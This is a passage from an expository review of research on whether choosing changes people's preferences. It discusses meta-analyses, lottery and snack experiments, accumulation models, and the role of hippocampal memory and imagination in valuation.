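Averages across studies suggest that choosing changes ratings, but by less than researchers once thought. One meta-analysis of uncorrected studies found an average effect of 0.61 standard deviations. Izuma and Murayama later pooled the four corrected experiments whose effects they could measure and found an average of 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.42.

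Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies with 2,191 participants that used versions of the design without the artefact. The average effect was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and they found no evidence that publication bias explained it. If two separate groups differed by this much, a random person who had chosen before rating again would show more spread than a random person from the control group about 61% of the time.

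This is good evidence that spreading is not only noise. It doesn't show which process changes the ratings, since value estimation, construction and value revision can all produce real spreading. The studies were also small, with an average of 51 participants each, and their designs have different weaknesses.

### A large test with lotteries

Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested whether choosing an option makes people more likely to choose it again when money is at stake. They controlled the first choice without deceiving anyone by making one option plainly better. For example, a target lottery paid £3.60 with a 56% chance and £1.20 otherwise. Some participants first compared it with a slightly worse copy, such as one with a 51% chance of £3.60, so they had good reason to choose the target. Others compared it with a slightly better copy and had good reason to reject it.

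Everyone then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor worse, in this case a 62% chance of £3.20 and otherwise £1.40. Each person did this for eight targets, and the experimenters played out one randomly selected choice for real money. If choosing something makes people like it more, the people who had chosen the targets in the first stage should have chosen them more often in the second.

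Before collecting data, the researchers registered their hypothesis, main test and exclusion rule. They recruited 720 people for the two main groups, lost two people's data, and excluded 132 who had picked a plainly worse lottery at least once. Of those who remained, the 298 who had chosen the targets later picked them an average of 6.05 times out of eight, and the 288 who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times (one-tailed p = 0.37). A baseline group that had never seen the targets picked them 6.06 times, so seeing them before had no apparent effect either. Including the excluded participants did not change the result.

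The researchers planned for 650 people after exclusions, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. They excluded more people than expected, which lowered the chance to about 76%. The chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, the average in the 2021 meta-analysis, was still above 99%. An effect that large on these choices is therefore very unlikely, although the meta-analysis does not show how much a change in ratings should change choices.

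In four of the eight pairs, between 86% and 98% of people took the target whatever they had done before, so there was little room for an increase. In the other four, where the options were closer, an average of 60% of people who had first chosen the target took it, compared with 58% of those who had rejected it. In a regression, the estimated effect of having been chosen before was 2.7 percentage points larger in these harder pairs than in the easy ones, with a standard error of 2.7.

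### Why the results differ

People have less reason to rely on their past choices when choosing between lotteries, because the odds and prizes are on the screen each time, while the appeal of a face or holiday destination depends on impressions and memories. But choices between lotteries still depend on how a person feels about risk, and the experiments by Spicer and colleagues showed that these choices are not perfectly stable.

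The difference between ratings and choices explains less. Alós-Ferrer and Granic note that most earlier studies gave people no financial reason to rate accurately, and people might adjust such ratings to seem consistent. But in the card-trick experiment, later choices changed as well as ratings, and a wish to seem consistent does not easily explain why people would abandon their real first choice without noticing.

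The most important difference may be that the first choices between lotteries involved no trade-offs. Someone who chooses a lottery over a worse version of it gives up nothing attractive, so dissonance theory predicts no change. She also learns nothing about her taste for risk, so a sensible version of self-perception theory predicts no change either. The null result therefore counts mainly against a version of value revision in which every choice adds a fixed amount to the value of the chosen item.

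This explanation may also cover the unreadable holiday destinations, even though picking between them involved no trade-off and revealed nothing about taste. The participants thought they were expressing a preference, as did the people who received the wrong face. If liking follows what people believe their choices reveal about them, both results fit with the lottery result.

The cue-learning experiment in *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories* is harder to explain by trade-offs, because an easy choice did seem to make people favour the chosen cue later. Its participants had to remember what each cue led to, while the lottery players could read everything on the screen, so easy choices may affect later ones only when people rely on memory. To test the role of trade-offs directly, experimenters would have to control which of two closely matched options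 people choose. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say researchers have not yet worked out how to study such choices in economic settings.

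## Measuring value while the person is still deciding

When a person rates crisps more highly after choosing them, her liking may have risen while she was deciding or only after she had chosen. If it rose afterwards, she is rationalising, and the change played no part in the choice, so an accumulation model with fixed values could still describe how she made it. If it rose while she was deciding, it helped produce the choice, and a single value difference can't describe the whole decision. The corrected experiments that Enisman and colleagues pooled can't separate these cases, because they measured liking only before and after the decision.

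### Rating both snacks during the choice

Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, asked some people to rate snacks while choosing between them. The 178 online participants rated 100 snacks on a 100-point slider, chose between 50 pairs and then rated all the snacks again. One group clicked on the snack they preferred in each pair. A second group set a slider for each snack and then clicked on one. A third group only set the sliders, and the snack they rated higher counted as their choice.

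| Group | People | Spread by the time of the choice | Spread by the final ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click only | 60 | Not measured | 2.1 |
| Sliders, then click | 58 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Sliders only | 60 | 6.5 | 2.2 |

The ratings had already spread apart by the time people registered their choices. By the final ratings, about half of that spread had disappeared in the second group and about two-thirds in the third. The final spread was almost the same in all three groups, so setting sliders does not seem to have altered the usual effect.

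Lee and Holyoak suggest that people exaggerate the difference between two snacks while deciding, which makes the decision easier, and that part of the change lasts. In support, they found that people chose faster and more confidently when the two snacks' ratings had moved further apart, even after allowing for the gap in the first ratings. Adding the slider settings to the first and final ratings also improved predictions of which snack people chose, though this was guaranteed in the sliders-only group, where people made their choice by setting the sliders.

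Noise could produce much of the spread during the choice. If a person in the sliders-only group accidentally sets one slider too high, she may end up choosing that snack, and her error counts as spread. In the group that also clicked, the first ratings of a pair differed by about 25 points on average. With normally distributed gaps of that size, slider errors with a standard deviation of about 11 points would produce a spread of 6.5 in the sliders-only group, even if nobody's liking changed. The spread would then shrink, because the final ratings contain new errors.

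The same problem affects a second measure of fading. Lee and Holyoak correlated each pair's spread during the choice with its change afterwards, and found average correlations of −0.50 and −0.43 in the two slider groups. Any error in the middle rating shifts these two changes by equal amounts in opposite directions. Even if values were fixed, the correlation would be between about −0.45 and −0.5 if all three ratings contained independent errors of equal variance.

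Noise does not explain the final spread as easily, because the experimenters used a standard set of pairs instead of matching snacks on each participant's own ratings. Across this mix of close and unequal pairs, the rating artefact should average out to zero. Steady drift in liking should not produce a spread either, since the two rounds of ratings were equally far in time from the choices.

Yet the final ratings agreed with the choices better than the first ratings did. In 9% of choices, people chose against their first ratings but in line with their final ones, which Lee and Holyoak call a change of mind. The reverse happened in 6%. No group rated the snacks twice before choosing, so practice at rating may have contributed to the difference.

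This is fairly good evidence that the ratings moved towards the choices, but weaker evidence that they moved first. People in the slider groups took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 1.8 seconds for those who only clicked, so they had time to decide silently and then set the sliders to match. Lee and Holyoak acknowledge this possibility and suggest tracking people's eyes to see when they start looking at the sliders. They add that the order may not matter, because ratings and choices reflect the same underlying evaluation. But the order does matter for telling refinement from rationalisation, because sliders set after a silent decision measure people's liking after the choice.

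People who registered their choices only with sliders may also have moved the sliders further apart to make sure their choice was clear, which would help explain their larger spread. The other slider group had no such reason to exaggerate, so its figure of 4.0 is the better estimate.

### Gaze and brain activity during hard choices

Voigt, Murawski and colleagues, in *Hard Decisions Shape the Neural Coding of Preferences* (2019), looked for signs of changing values without asking for ratings during the choice. They analysed data from 22 people who bid up to $4 for each of 292 snacks and then chose between pairs of them in a brain scanner. In the hard pairs, the person had bid almost the same amount for both snacks. Participants then bid again and made a second set of choices, which served the same purpose as Chen and Risen's control group.

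During the first set of hard choices, activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the precuneus predicted how much people's bids would later change. Other studies link the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to working memory, and the precuneus may help to direct attention. In the control choices, activity in these regions was not significantly linked to changes in bids.

A significant link in one set of choices but not in the other doesn't show that the two sets differ, especially with so few people. Izuma and Murayama had also warned that the change in rating for a single item is a crude measure of real preference change. Voigt and colleagues accept that the prefrontal activity could reflect another process that accompanies the updating of values.

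The eye-tracking comparisons covered 15 people. On hard choices, they looked at the chosen snack for 0.69 seconds and at the other for 0.63 seconds. The more their looking favoured the chosen snack, the more they later bid for it. But after allowing for the first bid, the estimated relationship was only 1.6 times its standard error, so it would not be significant in an ordinary two-tailed test. The gaze analysis also had no control for the rating artefact. If someone likes a snack more than her first bid suggests, she may look at it longer, choose it and bid more the second time, even if its value to her hasn't changed.

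Voigt (2022), in *Where do our preferences come from?*, tentatively proposes a sequence that would fit these results. In this account, the brain computes two values, detects that they are too close to decide between, gathers more information by looking at one of the items, and updates the values before choosing. The timing of the brain activity fits the account, but these data don't establish that looking at a snack changed its value.

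### Spending effort to become confident

Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, suggest that liking may change before a choice because people are reluctant to make choices they feel unsure about. When two snacks seem equally good, people think about them further, and what comes to mind may make one seem clearly better.

This account and dissonance theory make opposite predictions about confidence. If spreading relieves the discomfort of a doubtful choice, as dissonance theory claims, it should be greatest when people choose with little confidence. If it instead makes people confident enough to choose, then among equally hard choices it should be greatest when they are confident. Lee and Daunizeau also expected more spreading when people were unsure of their first ratings, because those people would have more left to work out. They note that the dissonance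 predictions are their own derivation, which a defender of that theory might dispute.

In the study, 123 people rated sweet snacks and reported how sure they were of each rating. Both predictions held. The average spread was 5.0 among people who made their choices after the first round of ratings but before the second, and 2.6 among those who chose after both rounds. So about half of the first group's spread would probably have appeared even if choosing had no effect.

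Noise could also produce the links with confidence and certainty. Ratings that people feel unsure of probably contain more error, which increases the artefact. If someone chooses confidently between two snacks they rated equally, they probably did value one more at the time of the first ratings, and the second ratings will tend to show the difference. The results are therefore better evidence against a simple dissonance account than for the idea that people refine their values during the choice.

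Lee and Daunizeau (2021), in *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. A person starts with a quick, uncertain estimate of each snack's value. Putting in an amount of mental effort *z* has two effects on each estimate. It adds *βz* to the estimate's precision, and it moves the estimate up or down by a random amount with variance *γz*. The movement is random because she can't know in advance what she will think of. Her confidence is the probability that the snack in the lead really is the better one, and she puts in the effort that maximises

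*R* × expected confidence − *αz*

where *R* is the importance of the decision and *α* is the cost of a unit of effort.

Suppose her two estimates are 5 points apart on a 100-point scale, each with a standard deviation of 10. Her confidence is then 64%. If thinking halves the variance of each estimate, her confidence rises to 69%. If the gap also widens to 10 points, it rises to 84%.

Each estimate is equally likely to move up or down, but she then chooses whichever snack is ahead. On average, the chosen snack therefore gains on the other one:

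expected spread = 2√(*γz*/π) × exp(−*Δ*² / (4*γz*))

Here *Δ* is the gap between the first estimates. If thinking moves each estimate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, then *γz* is 25. The expected spread is 5.6 points for snacks with equal first estimates, 2.1 for a gap of 10 points and 0.1 for a gap of 20. This pattern resembles the rating artefact, but in this model the random movements are changes in the person's own estimates, and she keeps them after the choice.

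Lee and Daunizeau argue that the standard DDM solves the problem of comparing noisy but settled values, while theirs solves the problem of how much effort to spend reconsidering values.

The researchers tested the model on 41 people choosing between foods. Participants took longer, reported more effort and changed their minds more often when their first ratings were close or uncertain. They also took longer when they would have to eat the food they picked. They spent less time on choices that cost them €0.20 per second, but did not report less effort on them. Fitted only to response times and reported effort, the model predicted confidence, changes of mind and spreading better than chance.

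The model connects many measures with few parameters, but it captured only 81% of the variation that simple regressions on the first ratings could capture. It also doesn't settle whether people are estimating an existing value or constructing a new one. Under strict value estimation, the two effects of effort should be linked. If thinking reduces the variance of an estimate from 100 to 50, the change in the estimate should have a variance of 50, equal to the uncertainty removed. Lee and Daunizeau let *β* and *γ* vary separately, so their model also allows people to construct a new overall value from attributes they had overlooked.

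### Can an accumulation model produce spreading?

In *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (2026), Lee and Pezzulo argue that versions of the DDM can produce spreading during a decision, even though the model's fixed inputs seem to rule out any change in liking. They used data from 457 people in two earlier snack studies, who rated each snack's overall appeal, pleasure and nutrition before and after choosing.

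They fitted three models to the choices and response times, then simulated new decisions. The plain DDM accumulated the difference in overall ratings. The multi-attribute version accumulated pleasure and nutrition separately and added them together. The staggered version also let one attribute enter later than the other, as when someone thinks about pleasure before nutrition.

| | Spread on hard choices | Spread on easy choices | Hard choices that matched the first ratings |
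|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.08 | −0.02 | 76% |
| Plain DDM | 0.31 | 0.04 | 66% |
| Multi-attribute DDM | 0.23 | −0.04 | 56% |
| Staggered DDM | 0.23 | −0.01 | 56% |

All three models produced more spreading on hard choices than on easy ones, as people did, but their spreading on hard choices was about three to four times as large as people's. The two attribute models also matched people's first ratings on hard choices only slightly more often than chance.

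The simulated and observed spreads do not measure the same thing. Nobody has a model of how people rate single items, according to Lee and Pezzulo, so they could not simulate the final ratings. Instead, they inferred a value difference from the running total at the end of each decision:

inferred value difference = final total / (*k* × decision time)

where *k* converts value into drift rate. They then subtracted the difference in the first ratings to get the spread in favour of the chosen snack.

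This formula can produce spread from noise alone. With two equally rated snacks, a bound of 1 and *k* = 1, the inferred difference is 2 if noise carries the total to the bound in half a second, and 0.5 if it takes two seconds. Both differences favour the chosen snack, because the total always ends on its side, but neither snack's value has changed. The formula also guarantees that faster choices between equally rated snacks have more spread, so it is unsurprising that all three models reproduced the link between spreading and speed. Lee and Pezzulo themselves say that accumulation noise is the only possible source of spreading in the plain DDM.

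The effect of attribute disparity is more informative. Disparity is how much two snacks differ in their mix of attributes, regardless of which is better overall. Chocolate and an orange may be equally appealing, one for its taste and the other for its healthiness, which gives them higher disparity than two chocolate bars that appeal for the same reasons. People showed more spreading when disparity was high. Both attribute models produced this effect, but the plain DDM did not.

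A small example suggests why separate attributes matter. Suppose chocolate scores 4 points higher than an orange on taste and 4 points lower on health. If a person weights the attributes equally when rating, the snacks tie. If she gives health a weight of 0.6 and taste 0.4 when choosing, the orange leads by 0.8. If the snacks differed by 1 point on each attribute instead, the same change in weights would produce a lead of 0.2.

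In the attribute models, a snack's pleasure and nutrition ratings stay fixed throughout the decision. The disparity effect therefore favours construction from stable attribute ratings over read-out of a single overall value, but it can occur even if deciding doesn't change how tasty or healthy a snack seems. It could also appear under value revision if people changed their attribute weights and kept the new ones.

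Lee and Pezzulo's models can explain spreading without dissonance after the choice only if the final ratings resemble the values at the end of the decision, which the researchers assumed. Their simulations therefore don't support the conclusion that the models fully explain spreading and remove the need for dissonance. The fading that Lee and Holyoak reported might explain why real ratings spread less than the simulated values, but noise in the accumulator could also have made the simulated spread too large.

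### Preference strength that rises and falls

Measuring preference at different delays could show whether it settles as a person thinks. In *Temporal oscillations in preference strength provide evidence for an open system model*, Kvam, Busemeyer and Pleskac (2021) first tested this with 105 students who compared pairs of restaurant gift cards. The cards differed in value, restaurant rating, meal cost and distance. After five seconds, one group chose a card, while the other pressed a specified mouse button. Between 3 and 45 seconds later, participants reported which card they preferred and how strongly, on a scale with 30 points in each direction.

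Average preference strength went up and down over the delays, whereas standard accumulation models predict that it will rise and then level off. The fitted average varied by 5.3 points among students who had not chosen and by 3.5 points among those who had. At 9 seconds, preferences were 1.25 points weaker in the group that had chosen, but at 18 seconds they were 1.7 points stronger.

A second experiment tested 62 people on gambles, with delays of up to about 55 seconds. Preference strength again rose and fell, but the effect of choosing was less clear. Kvam and colleagues concluded from the fitted curves that choosing had again made the swings smaller. Yet the total variation in average strength was larger after a choice, at 1.07 points on a 10-point scale versus 0.56 without one. The evidence that choosing steadies preferences therefore comes mainly from the gift-card experiment.

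We can also learn little from the results about how any one person's preference moved. Participants gave one rating per trial, so the curves combine different trials and people. Preference strength doesn't include which option a person favours, so a fall and rise in the average doesn't show that people switched favourites. In the gift-card experiment, the researchers fitted a curve with six coefficients to averages at six delays. Such a curve can pass through any six points, so its bends are weak evidence of regular cycles. The second experiment sampled many more delays, so it is better evidence that the average rises and falls.

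To explain the pattern, Kvam and colleagues compare an ordinary accumulation model to wind blowing sand against a wall, where it piles up and stays. They compare their model to wind pushing water, which hits the wall and sloshes back. In the ordinary model, a person has a definite preference at every moment and a choice only reveals it, so asking for a choice should not change the average of later ratings across everyone, whichever option they chose.

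Their alternative uses equations from quantum theory to calculate probabilities. It doesn't require quantum processes in the brain, and the researchers say ordinary networks of neurons could do the same calculations. In this model, a person has no definite preference until she responds. Each possible response has an amplitude, which can be negative, and the probability of that response is the square of the amplitude's size.

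Suppose a person can reach the same rating by two lines of thought, with amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5. If she hasn't yet made a choice, the amplitudes cancel and the rating has a probability of zero. If an earlier choice has settled which line she followed, the probabilities add instead, giving 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. In the model, making a choice can therefore change later ratings even if she learns nothing new about the options.

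A mixture of the two kinds of model fitted best. It had six parameters and beat the simpler models even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But the gift-card data consisted of only twelve averages, so fitting them well is not a demanding test.

Simpler explanations, without quantum mathematics, could account for at least some of the pattern. A person's preference may strengthen and weaken because she thinks about a gift card's value for several seconds and then about the restaurant's distance. Someone who has already chosen may remember her answer and keep her later ratings close to it. An option's faults may also become more noticeable as a person leans towards it, which would push her back towards the other one.

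Kvam and colleagues object that shifts of attention do not explain why the swings happen at similar times in different people. Otherwise, the swings would not show up in an average. People might consider the attributes in a similar order, at least at first, but it is less clear why their attention would still shift at similar times after 30 seconds. Experimenters could test the attention account by telling people which attribute to think about and when, then checking whether preference strength changes with the instructions.

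## Changing what people can remember

If a preference depends on what a person is thinking about, experimenters should be able to change it by changing what comes to mind. A person who watches moving dots for longer gets new evidence as new dots appear. Choosing between two snacks also takes longer when a person likes them about equally, even though the pictures stay the same. Shadlen and Shohamy (2016), in *Decision Making and Sequential Sampling from Memory*, proposed that the person uses the extra time to draw more evidence from memory.

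### From a memory to a running total

Their model case is an experiment in which monkeys watched a series of shapes and then looked at one of two targets. The monkeys had learned how strongly each shape counted for or against a target. A shape becomes evidence only when the monkey recalls what it is worth, so each new shape prompts a retrieval that changes the running total of evidence. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a region that helps plan eye movements, tracked that total.

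Shadlen and Shohamy suggested that a choice between snacks works in a similar way:

1. The visual system identifies the two snacks.
2. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people rely on to remember events, retrieves something relevant, such as the last time the person ate the crisps. It may also help her imagine eating them soon.
3. The ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex attach a value to what she has retrieved.
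4. The striatum, which helps to select actions, turns that value into an instruction to raise or lower the firing of other neurons by some amount.
5. Neurons that hold the running total change their firing, and the cycle repeats until the total reaches a bound.

By 2016, recordings from monkeys supported the last step, and brain imaging had linked the hippocampus to choices that explicitly require memory. Nobody had shown that people retrieve memories to choose between familiar snacks. The fourth step was conjecture, and so was the explanation of why samples arrive one at a time. A single retrieval may take only about a tenth of a second, and the brain could perhaps run several at once. Shadlen and Shohamy guessed that all the sources of evidence share a narrow route, or "pipe", to the neurons that hold the total, so memories can reach those neurons only one at a time.

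They also doubted that value neurons could supply the samples by themselves. Some orbitofrontal neurons signal an offer's value only briefly, so something would have to reactivate them for each new sample. Others keep firing, but their noise lasts too long for successive samples to be independent.

### The hippocampus and slow choices

The proposal predicts that the hippocampus will be more active during slow choices, even between familiar snacks. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* tested this with the 30 people whose repeated choices Zylberberg and colleagues later reanalysed. In the scanner, the participants chose between snacks and judged whether clouds of flickering dots were mostly blue or yellow. The researchers used a third task, in which participants had to recognise objects they had seen two days earlier, to identify which parts of the hippocampus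 were active during remembering.

In those parts, activity rose more steeply with response time for snacks than for colours. This held when the researchers controlled for how hard each choice was, and when they compared only trials within the range of response times shared by both tasks. The result is a map of brain areas that passed a statistical threshold, which gives little indication of how large the effect was. It is also only a correlation. Someone who decides slowly has more time to start thinking about past meals, whether or not those memories affect her choice.

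### Patients with damage to the hippocampus

Studying people with hippocampal damage is a better test of whether choices depend on the hippocampus. *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* (Enkavi, Weber and colleagues, 2017) compared 31 people who had epilepsy and hippocampal damage with 30 people whose epilepsy came from damage outside the temporal lobe and 30 healthy people. Everyone chose between pairs of candy bars and, as a control, picked the larger of two numbers. The researchers counted intransitive triples, such as choosing Rolo over Bounty, Bounty over Mars, and Mars over Rolo. Choosing at random would make 25% of triples intransitive.

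| Group | Intransitive triples, candy bars | Intransitive triples, numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal damage | 6.1% | 0.5% |
| Epilepsy from damage elsewhere | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Healthy | 2.8% | 0.1% |

When choosing between candy bars, the epilepsy patients with hippocampal damage were more inconsistent than the other epilepsy group, by about 0.7 standard deviations. A few very inconsistent patients raised the average, but the median was also higher, at 4.6% compared with 2.7%. Among 16 of these patients with usable scans, those with more damage were more inconsistent (a rank correlation of 0.68). The patients with hippocampal damage also took longer to choose than the other groups, so they weren't simply careless.

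In every group, triples were more often intransitive when the three choices were further apart in the session, which resembles the distance effect in repeated choices. This effect did not differ significantly in the patients, so Enkavi and colleagues argue that forgetting earlier answers does not explain the patients' inconsistency. The study's main weakness is that its control task, comparing numbers, was too easy to rule out the possibility that the patients had trouble with hard choices in general.

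The colour task is a better control, because healthy people find it hard too. Bakkour and colleagues gave it to six people with amnesia and 14 healthy people of similar age, education and verbal IQ. Each person also rated 30 foods from 0 to 10 and chose one food from each of 210 pairs. The patients were not significantly less accurate (p = 0.28) or slower (p = 0.41) than the healthy group at judging colour. But they took almost twice as long to choose between foods (p = 0.0004), and their choices followed their own ratings less closely (p = 0.0008).

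The researchers also divided each person's accuracy by their average response time. On this measure, the patients scored nearly two standard deviations below the healthy group for foods, but the groups did not differ for colours (p = 0.98). With only six patients, the true gap for foods could be much smaller. Three of the patients had damage beyond the hippocampus, and another could not be scanned. Each person rated the foods only once, so noisier ratings could explain some of the patients' apparent inconsistency, but not their slow responses.

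### Slow retrieval of a stored value

Bakkour and colleagues think the patients kept trying and failing to come up with evidence about the foods. A supporter of fixed-value read-out can answer that the patients still had stored values but retrieved them slowly and unreliably.

The DDM formulas show how this could work. A person with a bound of 1 and a drift rate of 1 chooses the better food 88% of the time, after 0.76 seconds on average. If she drew equally good samples half as often, she would take 1.52 seconds and choose just as well. If she drew samples at the normal rate but her drift rate halved, she would choose the better food only 73% of the time, after 0.92 seconds. The patients were much slower and less consistent, so neither change alone matches them well. Both changes together could match them without anyone having to construct a value.

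Bakkour and colleagues give two arguments against simple retrieval. The first is that looking up two values should not take longer when the values are close. This rules out a single noiseless look-up, but not the averaging of noisy values. The second, stronger argument is that earlier research suggests simple links between an object and its value do not depend on the hippocampus. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also makes people choose inconsistently, but without the slowing seen after hippocampal damage, which suggests that the two regions have different roles.

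They are less sure that people add up their samples. Each memory might instead give a person a new preference, and she might stop sampling as soon as one preference is strong enough. The good fit of a DDM can't be used to distinguish between the two processes.

In some choices there is no stored value to retrieve. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* (Zhang and Coppin, 2018) describes an experiment by Barron and colleagues in which people chose between foods whose ingredients they had never tasted together, such as tea-flavoured jelly. Brain activity suggested that people recalled both ingredients at once. This is good evidence that people can construct a value from memories when they have to, but they may not do so when choosing between familiar foods such as crisps and chocolate.

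Memory damage can't show whether people construct their preferences for familiar foods or read out stored values, because degraded stored values and having fewer memories to construct a value from both make choices noisier. A more informative test is to remind people of one particular memory and see whether their choices shift in the direction of that memory.

### Reminders of single trials

Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues (2017), in *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*, did this with slot machines. Participants made 130 choices between two machines, whose chances of paying out drifted over the session. After each choice, the participant saw a "ticket", a photograph of an everyday object used for no other choice, and won or lost $5. Occasionally the experimenters showed a photograph and asked whether the participant had seen it before. The tickets shown again in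 these memory tests came from an average of 39 trials earlier.

If a person keeps only a running average of what each machine has paid, seeing an old ticket gives her no new information about either machine, so it should not affect her next choice. But if she decides by recalling individual trials, the ticket makes one of them easier to recall. A reminder of a win should then make her more likely to choose the machine that paid it, and a reminder of a loss should make her more likely to choose the other machine.

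Choices shifted in this way among the 21 people analysed (p = 0.0009). The average shift was about 0.85 times the standard deviation across people, and about as large as the effect of a payout received two or three trials earlier. The researchers excluded nine others, seven because they nearly always chose the same machine and two because they did badly on the memory tests.

Participants had unusual reasons to remember their tickets, since the experimenters paid them to and taught them a memory trick. However, Bornstein and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment with four slot machines and no tickets. A model in which people recall one past payout per machine fitted the choices of all 20 participants better than one in which they keep a running average.

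The reminder effect is strong evidence against a stored average that only new payouts can change. It does not rule out value revision, because a person might treat the remembered win as a new one and update her average. Bornstein and colleagues fitted a model that combined the two processes, but the results were equivocal. The effect does not count against value estimation either, because a slot machine has a real chance of paying out and recalling past payouts is a sensible way to estimate it.

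### The order of recall

Shadlen and Shohamy also expected choices to depend on the order in which people search their memories. Query theory, which Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2007, applies this idea to prices. It starts from the endowment effect, in which people who have just received a mug typically ask at least twice as much for it as other people would pay for one.

According to query theory, people work out a price for something like a mug by asking themselves a series of questions, such as what is good about the mug and what is good about the money. Answering one question makes it harder to think of answers to the next, so the first has the most influence. Owners start with reasons to keep the mug, while people without one start with reasons to prefer the cash. When Johnson and colleagues had people answer the questions in the opposite order, the difference in prices between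 the two groups disappeared. Changing the order also produced a similar difference between people who owned nothing.

Query order shifted prices in a predictable direction, whereas unreliable retrieval of a fixed price would not. The result fits construction from stable ingredients well, since nobody learned anything new about the mug. Value estimation can also explain it if the first question biases which memories a person uses to judge how much she wants the mug. But few people have a settled price for a mug they have just seen, and preference reversals show that prices and choices can rank the same options differently. The theory also makes no direct prediction when all the relevant information is on the screen, as in Alós-Ferrer and Granic's experiment with lotteries.

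### Forgotten snacks and familiar photographs

Sebastian Gluth and his colleagues studied choices in which people could not remember one of the options. Participants learned the on-screen locations of several snacks, did a distracting task, and then chose between two locations with the snacks hidden. *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices* (Kraemer, Weilbächer and colleagues, 2022) reviews five studies that used this design. When people remembered only one of the two snacks, they usually chose it, even if they liked it somewhat less than average. A control group that could see the snacks while choosing did not show this bias.

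Mechera-Ostrovsky and Gluth (2018), in *Memory Beliefs Drive the Memory Bias on Value-based Decisions*, tested whether people avoid forgotten snacks because they assume that anything they forgot wasn't very good. They analysed data from 64 of the 90 people they recruited. The bias against forgotten snacks was large, at 0.78 standard deviations. Participants believed they had more often remembered the snacks they liked, and those who believed this more strongly had a larger bias (r = 0.36).

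The belief was partly correct, because people did remember liked snacks better. The snacks they forgot were slightly below average, by 0.11 standard deviations of liking, so a mild preference for remembered snacks was reasonable. But after Mechera-Ostrovsky and Gluth corrected for this, the bias toward remembered snacks was still 0.73 standard deviations.

Kraemer and colleagues conclude that people compare the remembered snack with a stand-in value for the forgotten one, and that they set this value too low. This account explained response times better than a mixture of careful comparison and simply taking whatever they remember. The bias toward remembered options was weaker when the options were unpleasant pictures or monetary losses, as if people dislike uncertainty more when they have something to gain.

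The memory bias shifts choices in a consistent direction, but it is little evidence of how people value the snacks they remember. Guessing the worth of an unknown snack is like relying on a prior in value estimation, and a person could do this while still reading out a fixed value for every snack she can identify. A test of read-out has to examine whether a memory changes how much an option seems worth to a person who can identify it.

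Vaidya, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences of familiarity and recollection on value-based decision-making*, come closer to this. They distinguished familiarity, the feeling of having seen something before, from recollection of where it appeared. People first saw photographs of scenes in the four quadrants of a grid, some once and others three times. They then saw each photograph again and chose between a sure $2 and a bet that might win $5. The chance of winning was 10%, 40%, 60% or 90%, depending on the quadrant where the photograph had first appeared. Photographs shown three times were no more likely to win than those shown once.

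People still bet more on photographs that felt familiar. The first experiment analysed 44 people online. Its estimates imply that someone who bet on 40% of photographs of average familiarity would bet on about 66% of those that felt one standard deviation more familiar. The effect also appeared for photographs they had never seen, with a rise from 40% to 50% by the same calculation. People rated familiarity just after betting, so they might have adjusted their ratings to justify their bets. Vaidya and colleagues put the two tasks in separate phases for a second experiment with 36 people in a laboratory, and familiarity still nearly doubled the odds of betting. They also tried this version online, but most of those participants did not seem to follow the instructions.

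People also used recollection, betting more when they thought a photograph had come from a lucky quadrant. But they remembered the quadrants poorly. In the laboratory they picked the right one for 28% of the photographs they had seen once and 35% of those they had seen three times, when guessing would give 25%. Because they could recollect so little, they may have relied on familiarity more than they would when choosing between snacks they know well.

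### Imagined meetings

Shadlen and Shohamy suggested that people also use imagination to judge what they like. If so, imagining something pleasant might have a lasting effect on liking. Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* with 49 people, who named acquaintances and rated how much they liked them. The researchers took six acquaintances whom each participant felt neutral about and assigned two each to high-reward, low-reward and baseline groups.

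On each trial, the participant chose between a high-reward and a low-reward acquaintance, trying to pick the one who would be more pleasant to imagine meeting. She then imagined a scene the experimenters supplied, such as Sally wishing her a happy birthday or returning her bike broken, and rated how pleasant it was. Scenes were pleasant 80% of the time with high-reward acquaintances and 30% of the time with low-reward ones.

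Participants learned to choose the high-reward acquaintances more often, and afterwards they liked them more relative to the baseline group. The change in liking was moderately large (a rank-based effect size of 0.49). Liking for low-reward acquaintances did not change significantly. Participants who learned to choose the high-reward acquaintances more often also tended to increase their liking for them more (a correlation of 0.40).

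A simple learning rule fitted the choices best:

new value = old value + *α* × (pleasantness of the imagined scene − old value)

Here *α* is the learning rate. If a participant values Sally at 5, rates an imagined scene 8, and has a learning rate of 0.3, Sally's value rises to 5.9. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the term in brackets, which measures how much better or worse the scene was than the participant expected.

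The choices are weak evidence of changed liking, because participants could have learned which names led to pleasant scenes. The later ratings are better evidence, and noise in the first ratings doesn't easily explain them, since all three groups started out equally liked. However, participants chose the high-reward acquaintances more often and so spent more time thinking about them. Choosing or repeated exposure may have contributed to the later ratings.

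If the ratings reflect real liking, this is evidence for value revision, because the participant's opinion of Sally improved even though she had done nothing. A supporter of value estimation would have to say that people mistake scenes written by an experimenter for evidence about their friends. Fixed-value read-out does not obviously explain the improvement.

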